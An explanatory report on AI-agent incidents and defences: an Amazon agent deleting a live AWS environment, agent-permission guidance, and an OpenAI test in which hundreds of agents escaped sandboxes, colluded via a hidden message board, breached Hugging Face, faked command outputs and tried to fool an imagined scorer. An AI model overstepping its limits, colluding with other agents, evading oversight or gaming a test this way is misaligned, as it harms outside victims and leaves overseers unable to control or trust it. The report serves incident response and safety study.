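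Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. It is less clear that a person would have, since an engineer who knows customers depend on a service has good reason to try a smaller repair first. To support its claim that the agent's involvement was a "coincidence", Amazon would have to compare how often people and agents with the same permissions cause outages. Its statement that it has seen no evidence of a difference is much weaker support.

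The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this affected AWS "entirely false", but GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* reports that a spokesperson later said the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

### The retail outages of March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that three months later, Amazon's online shop had four high-severity incidents in a single week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. These incidents are easy to confuse with the Cost Explorer outage, but Amazon says AWS was not involved in any of them.

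The Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone removed the phrase before a meeting about the incidents. The newspaper saw both versions. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

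Press reports also claimed that Amazon required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. However, CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the infrastructure of Amazon's online store, announced "controlled friction" for deployments to the store's most critical parts. The note and the denial can both be accurate if the added friction applies to all changes, whether or not AI was involved. The sign-off rule remains disputed, but Amazon itself announced the peer review at AWS.

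The failure involving the outdated wiki also differs from the one at AWS. The agent didn't need permission to change anything, because a person followed its advice. Restricting the agent's access would not have prevented the failure, but a colleague who knew the wiki was out of date might have.

### A reasonable command in the wrong place

Developers often delete and recreate test environments to get rid of a fault that nobody can find. The only downside is a few minutes of waiting. On a live system, the same command cuts customers off until the rebuild finishes, which in this case reportedly took more than half a day.

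The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a similar mistake. An agent tasked with maximizing a system's uptime might turn off security updates because they require restarts, which would meet the target but leave the system exposed. If Kiro did delete the environment to repair it, it probably made the same kind of mistake, since a new environment would not have had the original problem.

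Careful review of a patch would not have prevented the outage. There may have been no patch to review if Kiro acted directly. If it did write one, the code could have been correct, because the harm came from running a deletion on a live service. A reviewer who traced inputs and looked for missing tests would not have learned how broad the permissions of the engineer's role were.

The shop's two-line fix also wouldn't show whether the agent's account could delete the customer database, so someone has to limit the account's permissions before the agent starts work.

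### Setting an agent's access

Two sets of official guidance cover the permissions given to agents. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote one with five partner agencies, including the US National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which announced it on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The other is from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies and researchers how existing standards for identity and access could apply to agents, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which sets out ten principles based partly on the answers.

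These documents describe good practice and are not binding rules. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Applied to the shop, the guidance might lead to a policy like this:

| Action | The agent's rights | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code and made-up test data | Allowed | Nobody |
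| Edit its own copy and open a pull request | Allowed | Nobody until the merge |
| Read live customer records | Read-only, for one hour | The engineer who assigned the ticket |
| Put a merged patch into use | None | The reviewer; a separate system then deploys it |
| Delete a live database | None | Two engineers, who do it themselves |
| Change permissions, logs or backups | None | An administrator |

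The policy begins by giving each agent a separate identity, with its own account and keys. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* explains that if an agent works through an employee's account, a log may show that the account opened a system but not whether the employee or the agent did it. A separate identity would also have let AWS give Kiro fewer permissions than the engineer, so the mistake in the engineer's role would not have carried over to Kiro automatically. It would not have stopped Kiro by itself, because AWS could have given the new account the same excessive permissions.

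Least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its task requires, is the measure most likely to have prevented the outage. If Kiro's account had lacked permission to delete a live environment, AWS would have refused the command without anyone having to notice or intervene.

Minimal permissions are hard to set for an agent because, as Booth and colleagues point out, nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. Some repairs involve deletion. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that Kiro tore down and replaced the environment through CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds environments from a written description. Neither Amazon nor the Financial Times's sources are reported to have confirmed this. If Quinn is right, Kiro may have needed CloudFormation for legitimate updates, and AWS would have had to allow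 those while blocking replacements.

Amazon's explanation also shows that a rule isn't enough. The role was broader "than expected", so people at AWS presumably thought it was already narrow. A team can test an agent's permissions by trying a forbidden deletion from its account in a copy of the environment and confirming that the system refuses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular audits for misconfigured permissions. They also recommend checking an agent's rights at every request, because a check at start-up can be out of date an hour later.

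Backups need the same protection as the system they copy. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, deleted a production database and its backups in May 2026 after running into mismatched credentials during a routine task. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking.

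Credentials are the keys or tokens an account uses to prove its identity, and both sets of guidance favour ones that expire soon. NIST warns that long-lived keys tend to end up unprotected in settings files and logs, where others can find them, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. An agent might also find such a key and use it to extend its own access.

Short-lived credentials would probably have done little in the Kiro case, because the engineer was working with the agent at the time and even a key that expires after an hour leaves enough time to delete something. They would have helped if the excessive permissions were left over from an earlier job, but neither account explains why the role was so broad. Requiring the agent to request a new credential for each high-impact action would have been more likely to help, provided that a person or an automated check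 could refuse the request.

### Separating the proposal from the deployment

An agent that proposes changes doesn't need permission to make them. It can submit each change for approval, and a separate system with its own permissions can then apply it. The six agencies recommend dividing duties this way, with some agents allowed only to read and others allowed to act.

This would probably have stopped the deletion at AWS, or at least shown it to somebody first. But the approver has to see the effect of the change as well as its text. With some tools, changing one word in a settings file makes the tool delete a database and create an empty one. Many of these tools can list in advance what they will create, change and delete. A reviewer of such a patch should ask for that list and read the deletions first.

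The disadvantage is delay, because an engineer repairing a failed service at three in the morning can't always wait for a normal deployment. Teams can allow for this with temporary emergency access that a second person grants, but it should go to the engineer and not to the agent. An agent with that access would have the widest permissions when people have the least time to check it.

AWS added a requirement for a second person's approval. This would have helped in December if that person had seen that the agent was about to delete a live environment, but it is unclear whether the new rule guarantees that the approver sees what the agent is about to do. A colleague may approve an engineer's access to production before anyone knows which commands the agent will run. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. Kyler Middleton,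 an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production at all, with or without AI.

The agencies want a person to approve actions where an error could do serious damage, such as resetting a system or deleting important records. The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions those are, because an agent that misjudges a deletion could also misjudge whether to ask about it. The Claude Code team similarly sorts patches by risk, but here the need for approval depends on what the action can destroy.

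The agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice for individual users in August, after a later incident. Followed literally, the advice would have kept Kiro away from a live customer service. It would also rule out much of what companies now do with coding agents. Many companies will probably ignore it, which makes the other safeguards more important for them.

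Amazon could use detailed logs to answer questions that the two accounts leave open, such as whether Kiro chose the deletion or the engineer asked for it. A useful entry records which agent acted, for whom, with which permission and on which system, and who approved the action, if anyone did. Such entries would not have prevented the outage, but they would have sped up the repair, because the people on call would have known at once what was missing.

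The agent must not be able to change its own log. The agencies give the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

### People who approve every request

By default, Kiro needs the user's permission before it acts. Amazon mentions this in its defence, but the permission requirement didn't prevent the outage, and Amazon doesn't say whether the engineer had turned it off or had approved the action. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which fits better with the requirement having been turned off.

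NIST warned in August 2026 that people who get frequent requests may start to approve them by reflex. According to @IT, NIST compares this to a known weakness of logins that people confirm on their phones. An attacker with a stolen password can trigger repeated confirmation requests until the owner tires of them and taps "approve". NIST adds that relying too much on such approvals can weaken accountability, because the record shows that a person consented to something they may never have read.

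The comparison is plausible, but it doesn't measure how people respond to coding agents. Even a very high approval rate would be hard to interpret, because most of what an agent asks to do is harmless. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a week and two of them would destroy a database. A careful engineer refuses those two and approves 99%, while one who never reads the requests approves 100%. A better test would insert a few harmful requests into ordinary work, with nothing real at stake, and count how many people refuse them.

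Developers may not always check what they distrust, though the evidence is indirect. In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, cited by TechTarget, 96% said they don't trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always check it before committing it. SonarSource sells a code-scanning tool, and its survey asked about code, not permission requests.

If habit is the problem, more prompts will make it worse. They may also lead users to turn the prompts off or grant the kind of blanket permission that PocketOS's agent reportedly had. NIST suggests agreeing in advance on a kind of flight plan for what an agent may do, and stopping the agent when it departs from the plan. Under such a plan, the shop's agent could run tests without asking but could never delete the customer database. The engineer would review only the few requests in between, such as reading live records.

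This is compatible with the agencies' call for human approval, since they want it for actions that are damaging or hard to reverse, and those should be rare. Each request should describe the consequences of the action. A tired engineer could easily approve "Run this command?" but would have a reason to stop at "Delete the live environment for Cost Explorer? Customers will lose access until someone rebuilds it." It also helps to send the request to a colleague, because the engineer who assigned the task is waiting for it to finish.

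## The Hugging Face breach and the changing work of security teams

In the Amazon outage, one engineer was working with one agent, and it is still unclear which of them chose the deletion. OpenAI faced a much larger version of that problem in July 2026. It had started tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could hack, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for the attack, and the company learned of its role a week after the attack ended.

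### An impossible task

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which gives each agent a program with a known vulnerability. The agent has to write an attack that exploits the vulnerability, and proves it succeeded by retrieving a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to see what its models could do without them. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent off the internet and apart from the other agents.

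The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both of which study risks from AI. The three report that the instructions allowed each agent to exploit only the specified vulnerability, which is impossible in many tasks. ExploitGym's creators put the share of such tasks at 30% to 40%. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. OpenAI's figure may be lower because a model can sometimes get the flag in a way the task forbids.

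Nobody made the 198 tasks impossible on purpose, since it is often hard to tell whether a vulnerability is exploitable. These tasks seem to have driven much of what followed. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

### From messages to a break-in

The agents could install software from an internal service that OpenAI ran for them. In May, during training, some began using it to leave messages for other agents. On 8 July, agents in the ExploitGym runs set up a new message board there, and some used previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet.

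On 10 July an agent found working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, agents combined the credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands there. By 13 July they had run code on 41 units of the live system that processes datasets, and had downloaded four private code repositories.

One agent also opened a draft pull request in a private Hugging Face repository. It described the change as temporary network diagnostics and added "do not merge", and nobody merged it. But opening the pull request started the automated checks, which ran the agent's code. Rejecting a patch can't prevent this kind of harm, so a project also has to limit what its checks can access when they run unreviewed code.

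### Warnings that people saw

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The table shows four times when OpenAI's staff noticed something, the last of them after the breach.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI doesn't report a response |
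| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of the software service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later |

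The June alert worked, and the responders traced it to the right test. They still let the run continue, perhaps because hacking activity looked normal for a hacking test.

In July they treated the problem as a software vulnerability. They blocked the route the agents had used, withdrew a credential that many agents had shared, and reported the flaw to the service's developer. This was good work, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet appreciate that agents were cooperating through the message board. Like the patch for mruby, the repair stopped the visible failure but left its cause in place. Agents found another way out within a day of the restart.

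Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. They learned that Hugging Face had already revoked some of them in response to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's software service in its own records. The two companies identified the attacker by comparing evidence, and it isn't clear that either could have done so alone.

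### Which agents took part

An ordinary breach inquiry establishes how an intruder got in, what they took and whether they still have access. Hugging Face did this from its own logs, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents helped it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, a kind of evidence that victims almost never get. They record each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a task. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI studying the transcripts.

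The investigators first had to separate participants from the many agents that had done nothing wrong. They found 1,196 transcripts by searching for traces of the message board, and an earlier selection brought the total to about 1,300. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that their agents accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. About 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, so a list of every agent on the board would have included about 500 that took no part.

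About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with reduced safeguards.

The board contained about 1.2 million entries, but agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After the investigators reassembled them, more than 70,000 messages and files remained. The early messages were mostly requests for help. Agents then began to share ways of cheating, divide up the work and assign jobs to one another. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the traffic concerned Hugging Face. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others.

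Because the agents worked this way, a single transcript could be misleading. For example, one agent found the credentials and another was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's system, so someone who read only one transcript would have missed part of the attack.

### Why they did it

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and their reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this imagined scorer worked so that they could fool it.

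The investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. It labeled 97 agents as joining for information about the scorer, 89 for solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 because another agent had assigned them the work, and 21 to help other agents.

OpenAI offers a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to steal the answers. The labels fit both explanations, since most agents gave both reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the labels closely. A company could prevent this behavior by hiding the answers better if the agents were only trying to steal them. But if they were trying to deceive a scorer because their task was impossible, hiding the answers would help little, and removing the impossible tasks would help more.

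An agent's chain of thought is better evidence of its motive than a later explanation, because the agent writes it before acting. It isn't proof, since it may leave out whatever determined the action. These agents' chains of thought do show that many recognised the attack as outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a handful considered alerting a person, and none did. Agents sometimes held back. One asked the board for permission to email a researcher about access to a dataset, and another refused because it considered this manipulation.

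Training is probably part of the explanation. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings when their tools didn't work. In one exercise, an agent had to change the time shown on a post but had no function for doing so. It took administrator control of its test machine, changed the time and received a reward. Nobody had meant to teach this, but the reward made similar behaviour more likely.

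### How far to trust the investigation

OpenAI invited the investigators, set the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 to 13 July, a limit that Fortune (2026) points out. OpenAI's response was outside the scope, so the table of warnings above relies on OpenAI's own account.

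The investigators also had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered some of the attackers. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. Its summary of the draft pull request at Hugging Face didn't make clear that the request was malicious and its description deceptive. A person caught this error, but Wijk and colleagues expect that others remain.

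At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained command outputs that agents had faked. The ones the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see, which seems to conflict with this finding. Perhaps OpenAI means that no agent altered a log afterwards, and the investigators found no such case either. But an accurate log of a faked output is still misleading, so a reviewer who relies on a transcript should check important claims against records from another system.

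### Responding to an agent-caused incident

Nobody has tested a standard procedure for incidents like this, but the events at OpenAI suggest a sensible order of work.

The most urgent job is to stop the agents. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own storage in the hours between the alert and the first attempt to stop ExploitGym. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. Staff facing the decision they faced on 27 June would now need a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. The rule will interrupt some harmless research, but that seems reasonable for tests that involve hacking.

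Responders then have to revoke every credential that the agents used, created or left behind. OpenAI's staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. On 19 July, agents running a different model had regained administrator access using key material they found in shared storage, where earlier agents had left it before being stopped.

Security teams need to protect evidence before anyone rebuilds a system, including transcripts, messages, and the network and account records that investigators can check them against. When OpenAI replaced the software service in early July, it kept the old one's storage, which later helped it work out what had happened since May. Restarts can also destroy evidence, and they had removed parts of many transcripts before the investigators arrived.

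Tracing the effects requires following the agents beyond the company's own network. OpenAI found that the agents had also used an account at one outside company and taken over a customer's workspace at another. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and advises other companies to have such a model ready.

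The last duty is to tell anyone who may have been harmed. This doesn't have to wait until the other duties are finished. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the likely connection on the day it found it.

For a small team, the same steps might take an afternoon. If the shop's agent copied customer records to an outside server, someone would stop the agent, cancel its keys and save the session before closing it. They would then find out which records it had copied and tell the affected customers.

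OpenAI also made changes to prevent a repeat. It locked away the research model, cut most of its research systems' connections to the internet, and moved risky agents into stronger sandboxes with two independent network barriers. It also extended a monitoring system that checks agents' reasoning and actions and alerts staff at any hour. The company says this system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody acted on the one on 27 June.

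### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was much slower to notify the Australian government about an earlier breach. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

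Documents released by the government show the delays in reporting the breach, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. Another 29 days passed before the company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare. The email went to an address for public vulnerability reports, and staff first saw it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

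The most concrete consequence was that the portal stayed vulnerable. According to OpenAI's email, its agent had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password. OpenAI knew about this weakness for at least 29 days before the agency did. Nobody is reported to have exploited it in that time, but someone could have. Information Age reported in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email.

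The delay also turned a minor breach into a political problem. The government set up a taskforce, and the prime minister publicly criticised OpenAI for taking so long. Kwon apologised at the hearing and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. That is understandable, since an early report can be wrong, but the agency could close the hole without knowing why the agent had acted. A two-line message with the time, the server and the suspected weakness would have been enough.

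The message also has to reach someone who can act on it. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's explanation that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. A general inbox is a poor way to reach even those contacts. OpenAI now says it will notify affected parties before it fully understands an incident, and it reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours. That is a single case, and a company under parliamentary scrutiny has good reason to be quick, but the faster report shows that the earlier delay was avoidable.

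### Testing behaviour before deployment

ExploitGym measures what an agent can do. A team deciding whether to give an agent access to real systems also needs to know if the agent will overstep its task when it has the chance.

Such tests can put outsiders at risk. In July 2026, during tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that evaluates advanced models, an agent pressured a real open-source maintainer, who rejected its malicious code. That is encouraging for those who rely on human review, but one refusal is little evidence of how often other maintainers would refuse, especially when they are tired.

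Testers can protect outsiders by using a simulation, as AISI did in September with GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. But they then have to imitate everything the agent might meet, including people, and the agent may behave differently if it recognises the simulation.

After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often agents attack systems outside their task. In early results, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. This suggests that customers face much less risk than the July runs imply. But it also means that a result for the public product is weak evidence of how the same model would behave in a research system without those instructions.

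Even a large reduction in the incident rate can leave many incidents if enough agents are running. Suppose an agent oversteps in 2% of sessions and better instructions cut this to 0.02%. A company with a million sessions a day would have 200 incidents a day. Small tests can easily miss such rates. If the true rate were 1%, a test of 300 runs would find no incidents about one time in 20.

The conditions of a test matter as much as its size. In July, agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, and most of the tasks they discussed there were ones no model had solved. A short test of one agent with a solvable task would probably have shown nothing unusual. Behaviour tests are therefore most useful for comparing models or instructions under the same conditions. They are much less reliable for predicting how often an agent will cause harm at a company with tools and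 tasks the testers never tried.

### Changes in security work

The breach gave security teams new duties, at least in the organisations involved. At OpenAI, staff on call now receive alerts about what agents are doing and can end an experiment. The company is also writing rules on which behaviours staff must report, which teams respond, and who may stop or restart a system. Specialists in model behaviour will join security staff in these decisions, because an agent that quietly cooperates with other agents doesn't fit the usual categories of security incident.

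After the weekend attack, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Companies have also started searching old transcripts for incidents that nobody noticed. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and has notified more than 100 organisations, according to Information Age's report of the October hearing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that the review goes back to November 2025. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none.

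The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. This recommendation doesn't show that companies are hiring people for the work.

Security teams can take on more duties without hiring more people. OpenAI spends over $500,000 a day on its review, which runs on about 7,000 specialised processors, so AI models do most of the reading. Hugging Face also used AI to find and reconstruct the intrusion. Security teams may now need more people to check what AI reports, or the same people may be handling more work. Neither company has published staff numbers or working hours that would show which is happening.

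Evidence from AI companies in the months after a breach is also a poor guide to the whole profession. A hospital's security team may never run a hacking test, though it may well receive an email like the one to Services Australia. Official role descriptions help only a little. The NICE Framework, a US government catalogue of cybersecurity roles, lists each role's tasks and skills, but not how many people do a task or how much of their week it takes. Workforce surveys can measure this if similar teams answer the same questions every year, but many instead collect managers' forecasts of the skills they will need. The clearest evidence would come from studies that record how security analysts spend their time before and after their employer introduces agents.

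Predictions by AI companies need even more caution. OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of cooperating agents soon, and concludes that organisations must upgrade their defences and use more AI in them. But OpenAI sells the kind of AI it recommends, and though an accident with agents in its own laboratory showed that such attacks are possible, it didn't show how often criminals will succeed at them.

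The breach gives a better idea of which skills are useful than of which ones employers want. The responders on 27 June had the technical skill to trace a network scan to the right test, but apparently lacked a clear sense of when an agent's behaviour was serious enough to justify stopping it. The investigators needed to notice when an AI's summary made a malicious pull request look harmless, and the staff who wrote to Services Australia needed to know whom to call.
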